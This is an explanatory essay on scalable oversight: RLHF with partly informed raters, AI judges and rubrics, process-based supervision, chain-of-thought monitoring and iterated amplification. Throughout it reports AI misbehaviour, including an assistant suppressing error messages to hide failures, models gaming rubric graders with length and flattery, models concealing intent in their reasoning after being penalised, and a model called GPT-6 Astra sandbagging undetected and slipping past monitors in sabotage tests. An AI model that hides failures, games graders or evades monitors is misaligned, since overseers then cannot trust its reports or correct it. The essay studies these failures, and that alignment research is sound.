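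### Raters who see only part of what happened

More time does not help a rater who is missing the relevant evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does in this case. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only the log. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the rater does not suspect that anything is missing from the log, the assistant gets a better rating for a hidden failure than for a visible one.

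Let $J$ be the true average value of a system's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as it appears to the rater. They differ by the rater's average overestimate $E^+$ and average underestimate $E^-$:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

RLHF maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose it settles on a system that looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse. Then $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and $J$ is lower than for the best system, so either the rater overestimates the system more ($E^+$ has risen) or underestimates it less ($E^-$ has fallen). Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, in which the system sacrifices real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

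Policy A is an example of deceptive inflation if the commissioner sees only the number of reports. An example of overjustification would be a police department that prevents burglaries but takes officers off patrol to write long accounts of their work, because the commissioner assumes that anything undocumented did not happen. Making her more suspicious reduces the reward for hiding failures but can increase the reward for this kind of paperwork.

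One possible fix is to model what the rater believes and correct for it. In four toy cases, ordinary RLHF never produced the best behaviour, while a corrected version produced it in three, one of them by luck. The correction needs an accurate model of the rater's beliefs, which nobody has for real people. Even with an accurate model, the comparisons may not contain enough information. For example, when an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the reward model cannot learn how people value the difference from comparisons between logs, however many there are.

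### AI judges and written principles

If the problem with human raters is that they are rushed and expensive, an AI judge might seem like a good replacement. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried this at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, and they used no human labels for which responses were harmful.

First, a model answered harmful requests, criticized its answers according to written principles and revised them. The researchers trained the model on the revisions. Then a model compared pairs of answers using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. The researchers combined these with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train a reward model,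 then followed the usual RLHF process.

People who compared the assistants found the new one less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm. It was also much less evasive. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned to evade harmful requests because raters rewarded evasive replies to them. Writing the training goal as principles also made it easier to inspect and change than when it was implicit in tens of thousands of private ratings.

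But the reward was still a proxy, and with too much training the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. Bai and colleagues recognized this as an example of Goodhart's law and rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the more recent practice of grading by rubrics back to these principles. A rubric lists criteria for a particular task, and an AI judge marks each as met or unmet. The reward is $\sum_k w_k s_k / \sum_k w_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the commissioner's advice might give weight 3 to estimating the effect on actual burglaries, 1 to stating the costs and 1 to naming the main uncertainty. Advice that does only the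 first two earns a reward of 4/5.

Rubrics make vague standards more explicit and let developers train on legal, scientific or financial work that has no single right answer. They do not ensure that an estimate in a piece of advice is good, because a system could learn to include a confident number that the judge accepts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Training can raise the score by increasing the bias, for example through longer answers, flattery or claims that the answer is good. Researchers have seen models write long evaluations of their own work that fool rubric graders.

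*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared biases across several AI judges. Most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalized padding but still rewarded answers that were longer because they were more complete. Gemini and Llama judges tended to favour longer answers regardless of content. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, also varied between models. A developer cannot assume that a bias found in one judge will appear in a newer one, or that switching judges will remove it.

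Grading the same answers with a second judge can help detect the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a stronger judge from a different model family. A constant gap between the two judges' scores could just mean that one is more lenient, but if the gap grows during training, the system is probably learning to get high scores from the training judge without giving better answers. The method tries to reduce this by leaving out a random subset of criteria at each step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Both target errors that someone can find with a better judge or a better rubric. If the stronger judge also relies on the falsified household survey, the two judges will agree about Policy C, and comparing their scores will not reveal the error.

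### Does RLHF hide the problems it leaves?

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that RLHF is harmful because it selects for mistakes that people overlook. Engineers normally make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. Wentworth thinks RLHF breaks this process, and he calls it "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods for that reason. He compares it to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they also stop the software from reporting others. He adds that RLHF selects for overlooked mistakes even in weak systems that are not scheming.

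Wen's results support him on this last point. In the task-specific reading test, raters caught 59% of the wrong answers before RLHF and only 35% afterwards, and the models were small. The theory of partly informed raters also predicts hidden errors in the kind of case he describes.

Wentworth accepts that RLHF will probably fix some problems in the short run, and there is good evidence that it does. In Gao's experiments, the gold score rose before it fell. Anthropic noticed that its assistant was evasive and changed the training, which made it less evasive, and then did something similar about the stock phrases. Iterative design worked as usual here, on faults that anyone could see by reading the answers.

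The word "uniquely" is also hard to defend, because training against an AI judge has the same weakness of selecting for whatever the judge overlooks. The damage also depends on how good the ratings are, and they could be improved, for example by giving raters AI critics to help them find errors. Wentworth's charge is strongest where nobody has a more reliable check than the ratings. Wen's team could discover that raters were being fooled because it had an answer key, but the commissioner has none for her housing survey or the burglaries.

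## Supervising the steps of the work instead of its results

People often trust work before they have seen its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, even though they had never watched a similar telescope unfold in space. Archaeologists can't check a stone tool's age against a known answer, so they date the sediment around it and trust the date because the method is sound. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought used these examples in 2022 to argue for judging the steps an AI system takes (process-based supervision) instead of rewarding the measured result however the system reached it (outcome-based training).

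Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for supervising steps instead of results. A system built from steps that people understand doesn't need a measurable final outcome, so it can work on tasks like thirty-year forecasts. It also has no final measure to game. They expected that a capable enough system trained on outcomes would eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that was easier than doing the work.

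Stuhlmüller and Byun also worried that outcome-based training would be hard to undo. A developer who starts with separate, understandable parts can nearly always raise some overall score by tuning them all together. Afterward, the parts no longer do the jobs people gave them, and nobody can check them one at a time. They hoped that process-based systems could reject such changes, but one commenter asked why the people running a system would let it reject tuning that would improve their results.

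### A police adviser under both kinds of training

Suppose the city's AI system writes out the steps of its reasoning for Policy A (discourage reporting) and Policy B (prevent burglaries). The commissioner has rated thousands of similar steps, and a reward model has learned to predict the chance that she would call a given step sound. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Policy A | Policy B |
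|---|---|---|
| 1 | Victims file 6,000 reports a year (0.99) | Victims report about 60% of burglaries, so there are about 10,000 (0.95) |
| 2 | Many reports concern small thefts (0.95) | Many burglars use unlocked back doors (0.90) |
| 3 | A longer form would put these victims off (0.90) | Similar cities cut burglaries by a fifth with better locks (0.90) |
| 4 | So a longer form would make the city safer (0.05) | So the city should pay for locks (0.95) |
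| Chance that every step is sound | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Fall in reports next year | 2,000 | 1,200 |

Outcome-based training uses the last row, so it reinforces everything the system did to reach Policy A. Process-based supervision uses the row above, so it reinforces the reasoning for Policy B. Process-based supervision can also give the reward today, while the outcome is known only after a year.

The commissioner still has to be able to recognize a bad step. In Policy A, for example, step 3 is true and only step 4 goes wrong. A falsified household survey would still fool her, because step 1 of Policy B relies on it.

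### Better answers or safer systems

Researchers use "process supervision" for two aims. Some label the steps to make systems more accurate, because the labels help a model find its mistakes. Stuhlmüller and Byun mainly wanted to make systems safe, which means never rewarding a success that the overseer cannot explain.

The difference matters because a developer who only wants accuracy can label steps by their results. *PRO-Step* (2026) mentions automatic methods that have a model finish the same solution many times from a given step, then label the step good if the attempts tend to reach the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers of AI agents have to use what eventually happened to estimate whether an action was correct.

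Such a reward is given at every step, but it is still outcome-based. If the city simulated what usually follows from "make the form longer", it would see fewer reports and give the step a good label. Safety in Ought's sense requires the overseer to judge the step without using its results, as MONA does.

### Evidence from mathematics

The first experiments used school mathematics, where researchers can check both the answer and the working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on grade-school word problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another imitated complete solutions written by people. They also trained reward models to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. The outcome reward model learned from final answers, and the step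 reward model from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

| Training, and how the system picked its answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
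| Human solutions, step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of right answers, but training on answers alone more often produced right answers with bad reasoning. One solution from that training included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks. The last column is noisy because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if only one did.

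The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at catching bad steps, even though it was trained only on final answers. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, bad behavior can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

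OpenAI then tried a stronger model on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. Their reward model scored a solution by multiplying the chances that each step was correct, as in the burglary table. When it chose among 1,860 attempts at each problem, it picked a right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. On fresh questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

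The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which a large reward model labelled the same solutions in different ways, and step labels gave better results at every amount of data. The two methods performed about equally well when there were few step labels and many outcome labels, which may explain why DeepMind had earlier found little difference between them.

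OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented this as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. It added that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the announcement objected that the experiments were about capability and were relevant to safety only by analogy. That seems right, because the experiments did not use the reward model to train the system that wrote the solutions, so that system had no chance to learn to write flawed solutions that scored well.

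Both projects also used known answers to label steps. DeepMind's raters had a reference solution, and OpenAI's had the final answer. OpenAI also used final answers to find convincing wrong solutions to label, which made the labels about 2.6 times as useful in the smaller experiment. The commissioner would have to label her steps without known answers.

### Why reasoning models learned from answers instead

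Reasoning models are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The best-documented one was trained without step labels, which one might not have expected after 2023. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a first version that learned to reason from two rewards, one for correct answers and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran code on test cases. During training, this version's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

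DeepSeek used no learned reward models for these tasks, either for outcomes or for steps, because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs. Retraining the reward models would also have required computing power. The company had tried step rewards early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. According to the earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek already preferred fixed rules wherever they would work because they resist manipulation.

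*Stop Summation* (2025) shows that training against step scores can go badly wrong. If the reward is the sum of the scores, twenty empty but agreeable steps can earn more than five useful ones. The model in that study learned to write a lot of thinking that did little to solve the problem. In other cases it put everything into one very long step, or wrote only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", which the reward model scored highly because it could not detect that no solution would follow. The fix was to add a reward for verified answers.

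*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also describes step rewards as easier to exploit than outcome rewards based on a known answer. In January 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relied on outcomes.

None of this refutes Ought's argument, because DeepSeek succeeded on problems with answers a program can check. For writing and general helpfulness, it had to use learned reward models. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because it had found that using them for longer risked reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. But DeepSeek did show that a developer can get very capable reasoning without understanding or approving its steps, which makes it harder to persuade developers to adopt process-based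 supervision.

### Where developers use step rewards now

Step rewards are still used, but mostly in combination with other checks. *VeriGate* (2026) pairs them with a verifier on the grounds that step scores are unsafe as the main reward. *PRO-Step* applies them to systems that search for documents while they reason, where each step must follow logically and be supported by the passages they find. *BioPRM* (2026) checks biology lab protocols step by step and cites similar work in science and medicine.

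Another approach replaces the learned judge with a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that using a model to judge steps brings back the weakness that checking answers had removed. It tests each step against fixed rules about the kind of input and output the step should have. These rules are much harder to game, but they could confirm only that the police adviser's third step produced a number, not that the number was any good.

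### Rewarding the written chain of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and this text seems like the obvious place to supervise its steps. If the police adviser wrote "victims will give up if the form is long enough", a grader could penalize that sentence before anyone acted on the plan.

In a 2025 study, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, OpenAI tried penalizing a model's bad reasoning. Broadly, the model learned to stop writing down its intentions, but much of the cheating continued. One reader also noticed that, in the samples, the model had begun to drop words like "the" and "is" and had become harder to follow.

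Uesato and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that a model's written steps need not match the reasoning inside the network, except in strictly modular systems. In the kind of modular system Ought wanted, each step does part of the work and the next step builds on it. But a reasoning model can do some of the work without writing it down, so penalizing the text may change what the model writes without changing how it reasons.

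OpenAI therefore tries to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. According to a company announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning so that monitors can still catch it. OpenAI also disclosed that some graders had accidentally seen the reasoning, including in the training of released models. It fixed the fault and found no clear evidence of damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with that analysis.

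Process-based supervision is meant to reward an AI system's steps, yet developers are afraid to reward the most readable record of those steps, because doing so would make the record another proxy.

### GPT-6 Astra

Reasoning may not stay informative even if it is left ungraded. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a system's behaviour, such as deception. It found that models which think longer are usually easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* was still reassuring.

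OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, says that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes in that reasoning. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks.

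OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But to the extent that the flags depend on a model's written reasoning, a model might also draw fewer of them because it writes down less that is incriminating. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

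The trend could continue for technical reasons. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work between written words. The safety experts in the article worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read the reasoning, which would leave overseers with no written steps to supervise.

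### Sound steps in an unsound plan

Even if every step is visible, a series of reasonable steps can add up to a bad plan. The police adviser might suggest asking victims for serial numbers so that officers can trace stolen goods. It might then suggest moving the form online to save money, and closing any report that stays incomplete for 30 days. The commissioner could approve each suggestion on its merits and end up with Policy A. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that decisions that look harmless can have large effects when combined.

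Process-based supervision offers some protection here. As with MONA, training does not reward the system for finding sequences like this one, so they should arise only by accident. The commissioner can also require a further step that estimates the combined effect on reporting. But this protection fails if the system has learned a bad goal in some other way, such as from earlier training on outcomes, as today's reasoning models might have. Ordinary mistakes also accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of an error that she misses, a 50-step plan has about a 39% chance of containing at least one.

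Some readers of Ought's essay thought people would do more good by spending their limited attention on measuring outcomes better. Uesato and colleagues reply that better measurement only addresses tampering that people can detect, and may fix the most noticeable cases without removing the cause.

### The price of staying understandable

DeepSeek skipped human examples in its first model because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would hold the model back. Its later results cast some doubt on this. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that performance improved when DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable, human-like reasoning. When DeepSeek rewarded a smaller model for sticking to one language, mathematics scores barely changed and programming scores fell slightly. So far, keeping reasoning readable seems to reduce performance only slightly, if at all.

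Requiring a person to understand and approve every step could put an AI system at a much greater disadvantage. In Uesato and colleagues' example of designing a computer chip's layout, an outcome-trained system can try layouts and measure the power they use. A process-trained system needs overseers with detailed knowledge of chip design, and may never find a layout that works for reasons the overseers don't know. Uesato and colleagues write that process-based methods will need overseers who understand more in order to compete in general, perhaps with help from other AI systems through amplification or debate.

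## Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification gives an overseer a staff of AI assistants, then trains new assistants on what she and the staff produce together. She can divide up work that is too much for one person, as a police commissioner might divide the crime reports, the household survey and the budget among her staff. The overseer is meant to become more capable along with the system she is training. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the goal as building assistants that, however powerful, only try to help their operators and can compete with AI built without such care.

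### The loop

A person $H$ gets a hard question and splits it into subquestions. She gives each one to a copy of the current model $X$, then combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues write this team as $\operatorname{Amplify}^{H}(X)$. Developers train a new model to give the team's answer at once, without the splitting, which is the distillation step. The new model then takes over as the assistant, and the cycle repeats:

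$$X_{n+1} = \operatorname{Distill}\left(\operatorname{Amplify}^{H}(X_n)\right)$$

At first, $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can rely only on herself. $X$ learns to copy the simple answers she can give alone. Once $X$ can supply those, she can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns to copy those answers too. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that by the end of training the person's role becomes minimal, because several copies of the model can act as the overseer.

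The 2018 paper saves the person's time by training a second model, $H'$, to imitate how $H$ splits questions and combines answers. The team $\operatorname{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$ produces most of the training examples for $X$, while $H$ keeps supplying new examples for training $H'$.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. It searched ahead from a position, learned to predict the search's result, and used its better predictions to search again. But the rules of Go determined who had won, whereas nothing outside the loop defines a good answer in iterated amplification. The standard is implicit in how $H$ splits the questions and weighs the replies, so $X$ has to learn $H$'s goals while it learns to be competent.

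### HCH

If distillation were perfect and the loop ran forever, it could reach a model that another round would not change:

$$X^{*} = \operatorname{Amplify}^{H}(X^{*})$$

Christiano calls this imagined limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with help from assistants who answer exactly as she would if she had the same kind of assistants, and so on without end. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) describes HCH as a massive tree of people consulting each other and notes that a model would need infinite data, size and training time to match it.

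HCH is useful for examining what the training is meant to produce. If an endless tree of police commissioners would give bad advice, even perfect training would produce a bad adviser. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* treats HCH as the best available precise model of "a human's enlightened judgment".

A reader of Christiano's post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out that the equation probably has many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if the commissioner passes every question on unchanged and repeats whatever she hears back, both "yes" and "no" satisfy the equation. Building up from questions that people can answer without help should rule out cases like this.

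### A question tree for the burglaries

Suppose the city has tried Policy A (discourage reporting) for a year. Reports have fallen from 6,000 to 4,000, and the commissioner wants to know whether burglaries have fallen too. She could divide the question among her assistants like this:

- Did burglaries fall this year?
  - Did victims become less likely to report them?
    - How many people gave up on the new, longer form?
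    - How many used to give up on the old one?
    - What had happened to the people who gave up?
  - Do records that the police don't control show a fall?
    - How many burglary claims did insurers receive?
    - How many emergency calls did locksmiths get after break-ins?
    - How many households in the yearly survey had a burglary?
  - Did anything happen that would have stopped burglars?
    - Did residents fit better locks?
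    - Did the police change their patrols?
    - Did burglaries fall in nearby cities as well?

The assistants can keep splitting questions until each is as small as "Does this insurance claim describe a break-in?" If 2,000 more victims gave up on the form while insurance claims and locksmiths' calls stayed level, the commissioner can conclude that Policy A hid burglaries without preventing any. That conclusion can then serve as a training example, even though no single person could have read all the records behind it.

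She could also use a tree to forecast a policy's effects before anyone adopts it. Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for comparing two designs for a transit system. It covers usefulness, costs and risks, and combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much construction disruption is acceptable. The model is supposed to learn these judgments from the person along with the facts.

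But a tree can expose a false measurement only if other evidence contradicts it. The comparison with insurance claims would expose Policy C, which also falsifies the household survey. If the system could falsify the claims and the locksmiths' records too, the commissioner might get a confident wrong answer no matter how well she split the question.

### How errors add up

The tree above has three subquestions at each split. Two levels contain 12 subquestions, and four levels contain $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120$. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is

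$$0.99^{120} \approx 0.30$$

One remedy is to put each question to three copies and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of about $3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$. The chance that all 120 majority answers are right is then

$$(1 - 0.0003)^{120} \approx 0.96$$

The 30% figure makes the tree look worse than it is. A mistake about one locksmith probably won't change the conclusion, and the commissioner may notice an answer that doesn't fit the others.

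A more serious reason the 96% figure is optimistic is that copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. They have had the same training, may all read the same false record, and will often be misled by the same wording. Suppose half of the 1% is questions that every copy gets wrong. Majority voting removes nearly all the other errors but none of these, so the chance that all 120 answers are right is only about 54%. Asking thirty copies instead of three would raise it to about 55%.

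Training never expands the whole tree of subquestions, because the current model answers each subquestion directly. Errors can accumulate from one round to the next. In the 2018 experiments, the model was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team was slightly less accurate on questions at a given depth than the model was on questions one level simpler, because the team needed several correct answers from the model to produce one of its own.

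### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing problems. A short program took the person's place and split the questions.

| Task | What the model had to answer | Times the program made the splits |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where a chain of up to 63 jumps among 64 items ends | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined by other variables | 6,000 |
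| Union find | The label of the group that an item belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of all values whose codes match a pattern | 10,000 |

In the first task, a rule sends each item to another item, and the model might have to find where 37 jumps from a given item lead. The program gets the model's answer for the first 18 jumps, then for the next 18, and looks up the last jump itself. Early in training, the model can only learn chains of two or three jumps, because the program can answer those by looking up single jumps. Once the model has learned these, the program can use its answers to solve chains of up to seven jumps, and the chains keep getting longer in this way.

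The model learned all five tasks without seeing a correct answer to a full question, except where the program could work one out from simple lookups. Compared with a model trained on correct answers, it learned modestly slower at worst and used about twice as much computing per question, but that model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

The experiments usefully showed that this model could learn from copies of itself without drifting into nonsense, which had been a risk. But the problems came with a known way to split them, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real questions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the idea as in its "very early stages" and said that OpenAI planned to use human training signals later.

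### Strangers judging film reviews

Ought studied factored cognition in people, without any machine learning. Factored cognition means dividing a large piece of thinking into many small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the rest. Ought (2020) had people judge claims about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert.

An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

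The experiment covered 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, so it classified 69% of the claims correctly. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and two other sets of rules gave 59% and 55%. One level of argument gave 65%, too close to 69% to show that the second level helped.

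The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and some evidence could not be captured in a short quotation. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Clues to their age, such as a mention that one was a college graduate, were scattered through the review, and the second expert could not fit enough of them into a short quotation. Judges also missed it when a claim went slightly beyond its evidence.

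The arguments had only about four steps each, and Ought expected larger trees and better instructions to improve the results. The experiment doesn't rule that out, but it makes a 1% error rate look very optimistic for questions about the meaning of ordinary prose.

### Summarizing books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a much larger task, training versions of GPT-3 at OpenAI to summarize novels. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, until one summary was left. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, seeing only the text being summarized. Having them read whole books, which averaged more than 100,000 words, would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

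For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and over 15% got a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got these scores too, but averaged much higher. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) called this the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. It also noted that the tree lets a reader trace an event in the final summary back to the passage it came from.

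Errors added up here as well. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Training on all levels of the tree worked no better than training on only the first few passages and the summary that combined them. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Other mistakes came from splitting the book into passages. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only a short passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues also worried that the model would miss love or resentment that builds slowly, because each detail is too minor for a chapter summary even if the feeling dominates the book. The people rating the higher-level summaries could not have caught such an omission, because the summaries they were given had already left the details out.

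The project tested only part of iterated amplification. A fixed program split the books, and Wu and colleagues never distilled the tree into one model that could summarize a book directly. GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, but later models can read an entire book and don't need a tree to summarize it. A person who wants to check that summary without reading the book still needs something like a tree.

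### Does all thinking split up?

Christiano and colleagues reply that the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy, a model can still learn from the team's answers. Copies can also work one after another, so a task doesn't have to split into parts that can be done in parallel. Because developers train each copy only to solve the problem it is given, the team avoids the politics and conflicting incentives of a human organization.

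Each round trains the model to give the team's answer, but the model doesn't have to break the problem into pieces as the team did. It may learn a faster method that considers the whole problem at once, so an awkward way of dividing the problem can still produce a capable model. However, nobody has approved the reasoning that this model uses, and such approval was the main attraction of Ought's process-based supervision.

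The requirement that splitting help "at all" is demanding because it applies in every round. If a team of copies stops doing better than a single copy, improvement ends. For example, Hubinger says that if hard scientific problems require flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce, the method will produce less capable systems than competing methods do. The two experiments with people give some reason for concern, since both ran into trouble when the meaning of a passage depended on text elsewhere. Neither experiment let people choose freely how to split the task and then ask follow-up questions, so a tree that allowed both might have done better.

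### Yudkowsky's critique

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a team may not be well-meaning even if all its members are. He imagined workers who live for one day each, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. He asked how a long series of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. If none of the workers understands the method, none can tell whether the team is using it for good or harm.

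He compared the workers to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment. The man speaks only English, but he gives sensible replies to Chinese messages by following written rules. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man can't use that understanding to order the food he likes. Similarly, the workers' good intentions might not influence what the team does.

Christiano replied that he did not assume good parts always make a good whole. In his view, a system becomes dangerous because something in it searches hard for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in a way that does not introduce it, and repeat the process. But he agreed that well-meaning agents could together carry out a harmful search, which would leave the original problem unsolved.

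The commissioner's team could do this by accident. One assistant writes a thousand versions of a proposal, another predicts how she would rate each version, and a third picks the one with the highest prediction. Each does a reasonable job, but together they search for whatever persuades her. She could forbid this arrangement, but Christiano needs a general way to get more capability without any such search. He described his disagreement with Yudkowsky as being about how far thinking can be split up, and proposed to settle it by trying simple tasks on which they expected different results. The experiments by Ought and OpenAI were too easy to settle it, because none of them required an idea that no participant could understand.

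### Flaws that distillation copies or adds

Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid many of the usual dangers, and he credited Christiano with the idea. He doubted that anyone could achieve exact imitation. A program that imitates a great Go player so well that scholars can't tell the difference is harder to build than one that beats him. An AI system that could imitate people exactly would therefore have to be very powerful already, and developers would need some other way to make it safe.

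Approximate imitation gives a weaker guarantee. Developers can test whether a distilled model gives the same answers as the team, but they can't test every question. Yudkowsky compared this to checking a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program works, but much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send out radio signals. If testing missed a flaw in the distilled model, the next round would build its team out of copies of that model.

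Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said that his plan did not depend on it. The team, which should be smarter than the model it is training, would examine how that model reaches its answers and search for situations in which the model might behave terribly. He considered both hard, unsolved problems and wrote that he would largely give up hope if either turned out to be impossible.

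Hubinger analyzes a version in which the team inspects the model every time the developers update the assistant. The team is then always at least as strong as anything the model has learned to imitate. But the model might find a more compact way to do what the team does and become stronger than the team, and Hubinger thinks some of this has to happen for the method to be efficient enough to use. A deceptive model might also be able to hide from a stronger inspector. He suggests looking for something simpler than deception, such as whether the model chooses its answers for their consequences or only to match a fixed standard. Either kind of inspection would require tools for seeing inside the model that did not exist in 2020.

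### What it costs

A distilled model takes no more computing to run than any other model of its size, and most of the extra computing is used in training. Doubling the computing per question, as in the 2018 experiments, might be tolerable. Yudkowsky thought a slowdown of about twentyfold could be acceptable, but Christiano considered even tenfold almost hopeless.

People's time may be the tighter limit. The shortest-path task needed 24,000 calls to the program that did the splitting. At five minutes per call, a person would have needed 2,000 hours, or about a working year, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls. The model $H'$ reduces this work by imitating the person, but it can imitate her badly. Majority votes and inspections take additional time.

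### Where the agenda stands

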